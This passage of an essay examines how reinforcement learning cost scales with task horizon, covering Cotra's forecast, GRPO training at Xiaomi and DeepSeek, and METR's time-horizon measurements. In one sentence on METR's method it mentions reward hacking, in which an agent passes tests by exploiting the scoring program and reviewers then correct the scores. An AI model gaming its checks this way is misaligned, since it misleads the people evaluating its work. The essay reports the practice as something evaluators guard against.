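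A more careful Google DeepMind study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), found lower exponents of 0.44 for agents trained from scratch on the space shooter Starpilot and 0.43 for those trained on the dungeon game Craftax. If network size grows ten-million-fold, a b of 0.44 implies more than 2,000 times as much compute as a b of 0.56, a difference comparable to moving from one of Cotra's three horizon cases to the next.

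Their laws also predicted well, at least within each game. Using runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, they predicted the best network size at 10¹⁸ FLOP to within 3% in Craftax and 31% in Starpilot. They then used the laws to plan a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP in Craftax, which scored 54.0%, compared with a previous best of 20.6%.

Craftax also produced an exception, a range of compute over which a smaller network did better than a larger one. The researchers attribute this to the agent first learning to fight enemies, then largely stopping as it learned to enter the dungeon, which earned more. On their account, the agent had little use for extra capacity because it was exchanging one skill for another. They concluded that a single scaling law for all RL environments may not exist. They kept the discount factor at 0.999 throughout, so their results don't directly show the effect of the horizon. The results do suggest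 that small experiments can predict how much compute it takes to train an agent on a particular task. This is less than Cotra needed, because nobody can run small experiments on transforming the economy.

### Tasks in which actions have consequences

In the digit experiment, a label has no effect on which picture comes next. Hilton and colleagues' derivation relies on this independence, but few real tasks have it. For example, a programmer who misreads the specification in the first hour will spend the following hours on the wrong problem.

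In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured gradient noise in two simulated control tasks where earlier actions affect later ones: swinging a pendulum upright and making a two-legged robot run (HalfCheetah). They gave the agent its whole reward at the end of each attempt. When they lengthened the attempts from 5 actions to 200, the variance of the gradient relative to its squared average size rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot. The noise grew 41 times and 28 times for a horizon 40 times longer, which is nearly in proportion, with little sign of a constant term that would slow the growth.

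The digit experiment probably differed because the agents' own points were always included in the total, whereas a single reward at the end provides no clean immediate signal. Wei and colleagues also proved that if the total reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the attempt is, the variance grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. This case includes a pass-or-fail test at the end. If rewards accumulate along the way, so that longer attempts have larger totals, the standard bound grows with the cube of the length. These results describe the noise in one update, but the total amount of training also depends on how many updates the agent needs.

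All of this assumes that the agent sometimes succeeds. If it has a 90% chance of getting each step right and one mistake ruins the attempt, it completes a 10-step task about a third of the time, a 50-step task about once in 190 attempts, and a 100-step task about once in 38,000. Until it succeeds, there is no reward to assign credit for, and the expected number of attempts before a success grows exponentially with the number of steps. *h1* (2025) proves this for a simplified model of tasks built from a chain of skills. In that model, training directly on long tasks with only a final reward requires a batch size that grows exponentially with the number of steps, whereas starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them requires only polynomially many samples.

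Hilton and colleagues deliberately left out the problem of scarce rewards. Their agents had a one in ten chance of labelling a digit correctly by guessing, so rewards were never scarce. Cotra's effective horizon does include this problem.

### Learning from predictions

Developers can let an agent learn from an attempt before it ends by training a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. If a chess program's predicted chance of winning jumps from 40% to 60% after a move and the reply to it, the program can credit the move without finishing the game. This removes much of the noise from later moves, but the critic's mistakes affect what the agent learns.

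Larger batches average out noise but not a critic's systematic mistakes. In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues found that a method with a critic generally did better when batches were small, and that a method without one often caught up or overtook it as batches grew. Longer tasks required larger batches for this to happen. On the pendulum task, the method without a critic overtook the method that relied most on its critic at 4 attempts per batch when each attempt had 5 actions, and at 65,536 attempts per batch when each had 200.

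The critic also has to learn, usually through temporal-difference learning, which adjusts its prediction for one situation to match the reward received plus its prediction for the next. It can learn this way from old recordings, which is valuable in robotics, where new attempts are slow and expensive. But errors in each prediction carry over to the one before it. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simple chain of situations, the error at the start is exactly the sum of all the one-step errors that follow.

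Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested how much delayed rewards matter when data is nearly unlimited. They gave standard algorithms up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount, on four difficult simulated robot tasks. Performance often levelled off far below 100%, and every standard method failed completely on the hardest task, moving eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but were not enough.

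To isolate the cause, they simulated a combination lock with a sequence of up to 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. One version of the algorithm passed its predictions back one step at a time, while another added up the actual rewards over 64 steps before relying on a prediction. Both matched their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's predictions were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal.

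Xu and colleagues tested a similar lock and found that the one-step error rose roughly a thousandfold as the lock grew from 512 to 4,096 positions. If the individual errors had been independent and no larger on the longer lock, they would have partly cancelled, and the total would have risen less than threefold. Evidently, the individual errors either grew or mostly had the same sign.

Shortening the horizon helped a great deal. On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues got better results from adding up rewards over several steps, and from splitting the agent into one part that chose a subgoal and another that worked out how to reach it. Only methods that combined both ideas made real progress on all four tasks, and none mastered them all. Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* adds that these techniques reduce the accumulated error by only a constant factor. Policy gradients are much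 less affected by such errors, but they are noisier.

Developers can overcome noise in a policy gradient by running more attempts, which is the kind of compute requirement Cotra's formula describes. But accumulated error persisted after a thousandfold increase in data, and a change of method reduced it. A task's length alone therefore doesn't determine how much compute is needed to learn it.

When recorded rewards are added up over many steps, bad actions in the recording can make a good starting position look poor. Xu and colleagues therefore let the sum continue only through actions that the critic rates at least as highly as the alternatives. Across six groups of simulated tasks, their agents succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 49% for the best of the simpler temporal-difference methods. Yet 77% of the sums still covered only a single step, so most of the benefit came from choosing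 carefully which ones to extend.

Some tasks do require learning from the whole attempt. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) constructed small examples in which an agent that learns only from short segments can't find the best strategy, however much data it has. In one, a greedy action earns a point at every step but leads to a large penalty after the segment ends. Distant goals can make learning harder even when the reward isn't delayed. According to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), the further away a goal is, the less information it gives about the right next action, and the network tends to rely on irrelevant features of its surroundings instead.

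### Which way the forecasts should move

In an online reply, Hilton said that whether the 2023 results should raise or lower estimates of the compute needed for long-horizon training depends on what one had expected. People who had assumed that compute is proportional to the horizon should lower their estimates, because part of the compute doesn't depend on the horizon. But the experiment left out sparse rewards, and including them could raise the estimates again. The results also gave some support to Cotra's general approach, since RL followed power laws with exponents similar to those for language models, and the amount of training needed did vary enormously between tasks. Putting more weight on that approach could move a forecast in either direction.

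The intercept could substantially lower estimates of the compute needed for long-horizon training, but the amount would still be extremely large. If the million-parameter digit network's fivefold increase in compute at h = 256 reflects a straight line, a horizon of a million steps would multiply its compute by about 15,000 instead of a million, a reduction of nearly two orders of magnitude. This extrapolates from a toy task, and results on the control tasks suggest the reduction may be much smaller when the reward comes only at the end. Hilton and colleagues thought it unclear whether realistic tasks ever reach the point where the horizon accounts for nearly all the compute.

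The Epoch researcher who doubted the horizon hypothesis accepted the argument about gradient variance but found the horizon hard to quantify. Fitting scaling laws to the task in question could measure the horizon's effect, but this takes many careful experiments, and even OpenAI's earlier measurements of such laws had turned out to be wrong. It also works only for existing training methods. The alternative, reasoning about how long a task's feedback loops are, probably overestimates the horizon. For example, someone learning to run a company finds out within days whether a meeting went well or a customer was satisfied, long before the annual accounts.

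The researcher advised keeping a wide range of possible horizons and perhaps leaning towards the shorter ones, because developers had so often turned long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones. Another suggestion was to divide training into phases with different horizons and estimate the cost of each separately. This seems the most useful suggestion, since the experiments with digits, games and simulated robots all started with untrained networks, which had to learn everything in a single phase. Hilton and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large network of their type would need 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota practice as a person to reach the same level. They expected the gap to be smaller for networks that had already learned useful representations in pretraining.

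## How training on top of a language model cut the cost

The agents that work on long tasks today began as pretrained language models, so they had far less to learn from RL than the models in the experiments with digits and simulated robots.

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, described its whole training sequence in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). It pretrained its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. It then did mid-training, which resembles pretraining but uses material closer to the intended work, such as records of agents using tools to write software or do research. After briefly training the model to imitate good examples, Xiaomi began RL. Each update to the model used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and attempts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens.

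The 30 updates in Xiaomi's published RL timeline come to about 750,000 attempts and 100 billion tokens, or a third of one percent of the pretraining token count. Each token costs more in RL because the model has to generate it before training on it. Generating the attempts took 43.8% of the RL budget, training on them 43.5% and grading them 12.7%. The RL stage cost $2.6 million, and during it the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

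Cotra's formula implies that a network with a trillion parameters needs about 7 trillion data points. If each one had to be a complete attempt at a task, Xiaomi would have needed about nine million times as many attempts as it ran. It needed so few because nearly all of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's data points were single tokens of text. Averaging over data points of different lengths, as Cotra did for mixed training, gives an effective horizon barely above one token. The model is a long way from transforming the economy, so a transformative model might still need a much longer horizon. But Xiaomi trained an agent on attempts of more than 100,000 tokens without having to run trillions of them.

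DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, put a larger share of its computing into the later stages. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a budget for post-training (everything after pretraining) of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. For its agent training, DeepSeek generated 85,000 prompts and over 1,800 environments, which are small simulated workplaces with their own files and tools. Post-training still added little to the cost of the language model compared with the factors of a thousand or a million in the 2020 forecast.

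### One update, step by step

Both companies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the group's average:

advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward in the group

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at fixing a bug and 4 of them pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. In a passing attempt of 130,000 tokens, the tokens in the line that fixed the bug get +0.75, and so do the tokens from an hour of dead ends.

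If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Xiaomi discards such groups. All 16 attempts fail about 1% of the time when the success rate is one in four, 85% of the time when it is one in a hundred, and 99.8% of the time when it is one in ten thousand. RL therefore works by selecting among things the model already does at least occasionally. This limit loosens during training, because each update makes some behaviours more common, and the model can then combine them in ways that were very rare at the start.

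On most of its coding tasks, Xiaomi also has a second model inspect all the attempts and rank the ones that passed, marking down, for example, those that changed more code than necessary. Suppose it gives two of the four passing attempts full marks and the other two half marks. The program halves the advantages of the weaker pair, then scales all four so that they still add up to 3. The better attempts end up with +1 each and the weaker ones with +0.5, while the failures stay at −0.25.

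To test the ranking, Xiaomi trained its smaller model on coding tasks with and without it. Without the ranking, attempts quickly got longer until many hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving reliably. With it, attempts grew longer slowly, and the pass rate was still rising at update 52.

### At most one bit per attempt

A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, the same as the toss of a fair coin, however long the attempt. It carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, and carries 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At the 25% rate, the group of 16 attempts at the bug yields at most 13 bits, and the model had to write about two million tokens to produce them.

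Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared this with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A language model chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so learning the next one could provide about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of this, and Ord estimated that about 3 bits remain for most of pretraining. The reasoning models of early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens on a hard maths problem, so reinforcement learning gave them less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guessed that a model would write a million tokens, which would give less than a millionth of a bit per token.

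Ord concluded that the move to RL had cut the information available from an hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million, and that this factor would grow as tasks got longer. A month-long project with a single verdict at the end would supply one bit a month. He cautioned that these figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, that partial credit might raise them, and that much of the information in pretraining is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

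The pass-or-fail results of Xiaomi's 750,000 attempts could have supplied at most 94 kilobytes of information, while 30 trillion tokens at 3 bits each come to about 11 terabytes. The model still gained 14 points on DeepSWE. The extra grading helped, but it can't have closed much of the gap between those two amounts of information.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who at first agreed with Ord's reasoning, tried to explain the discrepancy in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). In pretraining, a model learns about everything in the text, but only a little of that relates to completing tasks. In RL, it gets very little information, but all of it is about whether the task succeeded. Millidge pointed out that RL can produce large gains in as few as ten updates. If the amount of information determined how much a model learned, imitating every token of its own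 successful attempts should work better than RL, but in practice it works worse.

Millidge called the explanation speculative, and it rests more on general experience than on controlled tests. But it fits the way developers now train agents. If RL can change a model only slightly, earlier training has to bring it close to the desired behavior, which would explain why mid-training has become so important. The same limit would also explain why the old game-playing programs needed so much practice, since they had to learn everything from rewards.

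Ord's argument about length still holds despite this reply. If every attempt is ten times longer, each result takes about ten times as much compute, as in Cotra's formula. But the multiplier applies only to the attempts made during RL, which are a tiny part of the training data.

### What became of Cotra's six shortcuts

Cotra had foreseen much of this. The 2020 report lists six ways researchers might shorten the effective horizon, though Cotra wrote that using them fully would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how. Cotra thought they were more likely to bring horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Developers have since tried most of them, with varying success.

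**Feedback and demonstrations.** People often know which behaviour will help later and can reward it immediately, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can also copy someone who does the job well. Developers rely heavily on both methods, although the teacher is now often another AI. For *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers had a DeepSeek model plan trips and kept 1,198 of its successful attempts as examples. After imitating these, smaller models practised on about 1,000 further tasks, making up to 60 tool calls (single uses of a search engine, calculator or other program) in each attempt. The search agent in *OpenSeeker-v2* (2026) learned only by imitating 10,600 examples and could make up to 200 tool calls per question.

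Imitation takes less computation because the model doesn't have to produce new attempts. In one comparison, *Agentic-DPO* (2026) found that an update with GRPO took 13.6 times as long as one with imitation. But a model that only imitates doesn't learn what happens after its own mistakes unless the examples cover them. In *T1* (2026), which trained an agent to use a computer's command line, imitation added 5.6 percentage points to the score and RL added another 14.6. So demonstrations are a good way to get a model to the point where RL works, but they don't replace RL.

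Rewards for partial progress shorten the horizon more directly. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) examined GRPO training on simulated household chores and found that 39–47% of attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed, earning the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 environments that measure progress throughout a task, and used the measurements as rewards at each step. This made training more efficient and let their models learn some tasks that had been impossible to train on before. Building the measurements is the difficult part. A program can count how many parts of a website work, but measuring whether a research project is a third of the way to a discovery is much harder.

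Cotra suggested training a model to reach a difficult decision through many short reasoning steps, then teaching it to reach the same decision directly. Today's reasoning models do string steps together, but developers mostly reward the final answer and leave the model to work out the steps. Reasoning in steps makes each attempt longer. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's reasoning model used about 23,000 tokens on a competition maths problem, up from 12,000 in the original. The extra tokens are still worthwhile if they raise the success rate from almost nothing to a level at which the model can learn through RL.

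DeepSeek also uses something like the last part of Cotra's idea. For DeepSeek-V3.2 it trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, each with a large amount of RL, and then trained the final model on their output. This model was only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap. A developer can do the compute-heavy RL once and pass on the results by imitation, which gives feedback at every token.

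The average training horizon can stay short if the long-range part of a task needs few examples. For instance, an agent might have to control a complicated body and also discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Learning to walk takes a lot of practice, but the feedback is quick. Learning which direction to walk has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but it is a single fact and so needs few examples. With N data points that have a one-step horizon and M that have a 10,000-step horizon, the average is (N + 10,000M)/(N + M), so a million short ones and ten long ones average only 1.1 steps. Cotra's real example was OpenAI's Dota program, which used a horizon of about two minutes in a game lasting about twenty minutes and made up for mediocre strategy with fast fighting.

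Training on top of a language model has probably contributed the most. Besides Xiaomi's run, several smaller projects trained agents for long tasks with surprisingly few examples. *QUEST* (2026) trained its research agent on 8,000 synthetic tasks for imitation and RL combined. Training on the travel tasks used eight RL attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, repeated five times, for a total of roughly 40,000. It isn't clear why so few are enough. Long-range skill may be simple, as in the walking example, or the models may have learned most of it earlier from text in which people describe their plans and how they turned out. Either way, developers did not need to run trillions of long attempts to teach it.

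**Jobs that are short by nature.** Some work splits into separate cases with results after a few hours or days, and Cotra gave examples from law, medicine, computer security and venture capital. Developers chose tasks with even quicker feedback. Programming made up 68% of Xiaomi's RL tasks, and most of the rest involved using office software, designing web pages and reproducing known security flaws. Automatic tests or another model can grade all of these within minutes of the agent stopping. For office work, Xiaomi built local imitations of commercial software that it could reset after each attempt. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) put the full cost of such training at between $2.90 and $11.80 per environment. Because the developers chose problems without long delays, their success is only weak evidence of how hard it would be to learn from feedback that is unavoidably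 delayed.

When an agent acts only at the beginning of a task and then waits for the consequences, developers could stop it early and simulate the rest. An investor might spend a week choosing a company and five years finding out whether the choice was good. Simulating those five years could cost much less than running the agent throughout. Neither Xiaomi nor DeepSeek trained this way, and it would be useful only with a simulation that people trusted.

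Xiaomi found a way to stop long attempts from holding up training. When it has enough finished attempts for an update, it pauses the unfinished ones, updates the model and lets the new version continue them. This reduces the waiting time that worried Cotra but saves little computation, and the new version has to reprocess the earlier part of each paused attempt before continuing it.

### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

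Cotra's remaining suggestion was that a model might learn to do long tasks by practising short ones. A child who has understood how to add three-digit numbers can add ten-digit numbers too. If agents generalise this way, developers can avoid most training on long tasks. Researchers have tested this idea more carefully than any of the other shortcuts.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* isolated the effect of length by using tasks that had the same rules and required the same reasoning, but differed in how many actions they took. Training became severely unstable on the longer tasks, so starting from a language model doesn't remove the problem of delayed rewards. Agents trained with a shortened horizon did better on the longer versions than agents trained at full length. Most of these experiments used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, so a much larger model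 might tolerate longer tasks before training becomes unstable.

*h1* got similar results by linking grade-school maths problems into chains and gradually lengthening them. The model improved on long chains and on competition problems that are hard for other reasons. But *R-Horizon* (2025) found that much of the benefit of RL on single problems can disappear when problems are combined. This training raised a model's score on a set of competition questions by 36.6 points, but by only 9.1 points when the model had to solve two in a row. If the model had to get both answers right, and its chance of solving each problem didn't depend on the other, the gain on pairs would have been at least 13 points, even from a starting score of zero. So combining the problems must have made them harder.

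A developer can also vary how long an agent may keep trying. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The agent with 5 steps learned fastest at first but soon got worse with further training. Higher limits helped on complicated websites, where an agent has to look around before it can act, but made little difference on simple ones. The researchers concluded that the limit should start low and rise during training.

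Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, asked when the limit on interactions should stop rising. They trained agents with different fixed limits on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps, and on a test of tool use. Success rates rose with the limit up to a point and then levelled off, but the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of interactions.

The remedy is to base the limit on what the agent can already do. The program records the lengths of recent successful attempts, finds the length that 90% of them stay within, and adds a few interactions for exploration. If 90% of successes take no more than 18 interactions and the program adds 5, the limit rises or falls gradually towards 23. Whether the limit started at 10 or 50, it settled in the range where success had levelled off. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters both succeeded more often than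 with fixed limits or limits that only rose, and used up to 25% fewer tokens per update.

The levelling off shows how many interactions were useful for a particular agent on particular tasks, not a limit on the length of tasks that agents can learn. Zhang and colleagues expected that number to rise as agents improved. Giving an agent more time than it needs can do harm. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained on the longest examples sometimes finished a simple job, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the solution while trying to fix it.

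These experiments indicate that long tasks are harder to learn from than short ones even when everything else is equal, so the 2020 report was right that horizon length matters. But agents also transfer a good deal of what they learn on short tasks to somewhat longer ones, and developers can lengthen the tasks in stages. Nobody has established how far this transfer extends. The controlled experiments involve tens of actions or short chains of problems, and transfer from ten-step tasks to thirty-step tasks is weak evidence that an agent could transfer skills from day-long tasks to year-long ones.

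### Was the rapid growth a one-off?

If RL made long tasks affordable partly because developers had hardly used it before, the improvement could slow once RL becomes a large part of the budget. A forecaster made this argument online in February 2026, after METR's new measurements showed time horizons growing much faster since 2024 than before. The forecaster thought companies had got a temporary boost by scaling up RL from very little, and that growth would probably return to its earlier rate in 2026 or 2027.

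If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a developer can increase it a hundredfold and only double the total cost of training. Another hundredfold increase would make training about fifty times more expensive again. At DeepSeek's 10%, a tenfold increase is enough to double the total. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord adds that RL is a costly way to improve a model. He estimated from OpenAI's published results that it takes 10,000 times more RL to match the improvement from letting a model use 100 times more computation on each problem. On this view, the easy gains came from the low starting point, and most later ones will require models to use more computation on each problem, which makes them more expensive to use.

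Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how RL scales. Both points weaken Ord's forecast. His ratio comes from a few charts of early reasoning models, and developers have since improved their environments, grading and mid-training. These improvements make a given amount of RL more productive, so progress doesn't depend only on how much RL a company can buy.

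Longer attempts will also use up part of any budget increase. Xiaomi's RL attempts used about 100 billion tokens in total. With the same number of attempts, each ten times longer, the total would be a trillion, only 3% of the number used in pretraining. If they were a thousand times longer, it would be 100 trillion, more than three times the pretraining number, and each token would cost more. The number of attempts could also rise, because longer tasks tend to give noisier results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, notes that no universal multiplier based on length alone determines by how much. So the penalty for long horizons may have been too small to notice so far, and could become serious if attempts become another hundred or thousand times longer.

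METR was still finding rapid growth in November 2026, so the slowdown had not arrived by the early end of the forecaster's range. The argument could still be right, because the leading companies may have had more room to expand RL than outsiders thought. But even if the growth is a one-off, the agents will keep the abilities they gained. How cheaply developers got this far matters most for the 2020 cost estimate, and a later slowdown wouldn't change it.

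### Are developers teaching the skills one at a time?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, has a different reason to doubt that recent progress will extend to broader work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that developers are building skills into their models one by one, buying environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, because they learn what they need on the job, and much of it is specific to one company or even one day. Patel described a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody would build a separate training program for every such detail of every job.

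In a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel put more emphasis on how much data models need. Each new skill requires hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may attempt a practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would try it once or twice. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens.

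Some recent results count against the strongest version of this objection, in which skills don't transfer beyond the setting they were trained in. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained on long office tasks improved on five outside tests, including two of software engineering, although its training included no software tasks. The agent had become more careful about setting itself smaller goals and checking its work, which is useful in both kinds of job, but the researchers didn't prove that these habits caused the improvement. Hu and colleagues also saw gains on command-line tests that they hadn't used in training. Xiaomi found that its coding agents improved from about 50% to 66% on average in three agent programs that were built by other companies or researchers and not used in training.

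These transfers are between fairly similar kinds of computer work, so they don't show that a model could learn an unfamiliar profession by doing it. Like Patel, Ord and Millidge expect RL to produce narrower improvements than pretraining did. A commenter on Patel's first essay suggested two ways around this. A model that had practised in enough different environments might learn to cope with new ones by taking notes as it works, or thousands of copies of an agent might identify the skills they lack and build the training environments themselves. The second approach would still be inefficient, but it could be fast.

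Patel concedes in a later essay that the inefficiency may not matter much commercially. A company trains a skill once and then sells it in billions of conversations, so it can afford to give a model far more practice than any human student gets. The same reasoning applies to the cost of long horizons. A thousand separate RL runs at Xiaomi's price would cost $2.6 billion, far less than multiplying all of pretraining by a million. If Patel is right, the cost of training depends more on the number of skills than on the length of the tasks.

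This holds only for skills that a developer can turn into a practice task with a quick check at the end. Learning a new field as efficiently as a person does was the ability that led Cotra to consider horizons of months or years, and Patel thinks current agents lack it. He expects agents to get better at learning from experience gradually, and in December 2025 he thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. It is still unclear whether exercises lasting a few hours could develop this ability. If they can't, the methods that made today's agents affordable would not be enough, and the long-horizon case would still apply to the ability for which Cotra proposed it.

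## How task horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

Developers kept reinforcement learning affordable partly by choosing tasks that a program can grade within minutes. METR's tests, the main evidence that agents can now do long tasks, mostly use the same kind of task. METR turns the results into a time horizon by timing people on the tasks and fitting a curve, and both steps can introduce error.

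### From timed tasks to a horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 157 take from about a minute to 30 hours, and range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to writing software, training a classifier or finding a security flaw. The other five are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

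METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. Each task usually has about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

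METR first tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. The resulting agent then attempts each test task six to eight times, and each attempt runs until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct any affected scores.

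For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual results most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Sixteen tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated tasks. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

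p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's original results for OpenAI's GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If the probability of success p follows a logistic curve in the log of task length, with slope β, then 1/p − 1 is 1/4 at the 80% horizon and 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.81. This curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a ten-hour task. It puts the 90% horizon at 9 minutes and the 99% horizon at half a minute.

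The last of these figures is calculated rather than measured. METR estimates in the note on misreadings that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could pass 99% of the tasks, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent such a task therefore needs to know what kind of task it is as well as its length.

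METR's curve is a convenient fit to the data, but it doesn't explain how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared its curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The researchers concluded that such a horizon summarises results on one set of problems with one human baseline, and isn't a fixed property of the model.

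### Growth from seconds to more than a day

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The table gives old and new figures where both exist, and the intervals are for the new figures.

| Model | Released | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
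| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
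| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | – | up to 27 hours, on new tasks | – |

Opus 4.6 has two figures for the same tasks, one from before and one from after METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program in March. The table's figures for the 2025 models predate that correction, so they are probably somewhat high.

METR calculates the confidence intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. The intervals are wide for the newest models because the suite had few tasks that those models couldn't do, and such tasks are needed to estimate the length at which a model fails half the time. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends entirely on extrapolating the curve.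 When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The March 2025 paper that introduced the measure found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in one year and 11 in two, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10 in one year and 100 in two.

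METR's January figures already showed the faster growth, though the rate depended on the tasks. For models released since 2023, horizons doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. For models released since 2024, they doubled every 109 days on the old suite and every 89 days on the new one, or seventeenfold a year. The new suite made the trend between GPT-4 and GPT-5 steeper by lowering GPT-4's estimate by 35% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties. The March correction lowered the strongest models' horizons, which would have made the trend a little less steep.

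For the same reason, the last two rows of the table can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Their figures come from different tasks, and the January revision moved individual models' horizons by more than half without any change in the models. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November would give a doubling time of nearly eight months and make growth appear to have slowed sharply. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is better evidence of the growth rate. It is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, so it is not evidence that growth is still speeding up.

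### The November 2026 update

For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks that require judgment and tasks that would take people much longer than most in the old suite. The 27-hour horizon applies to tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

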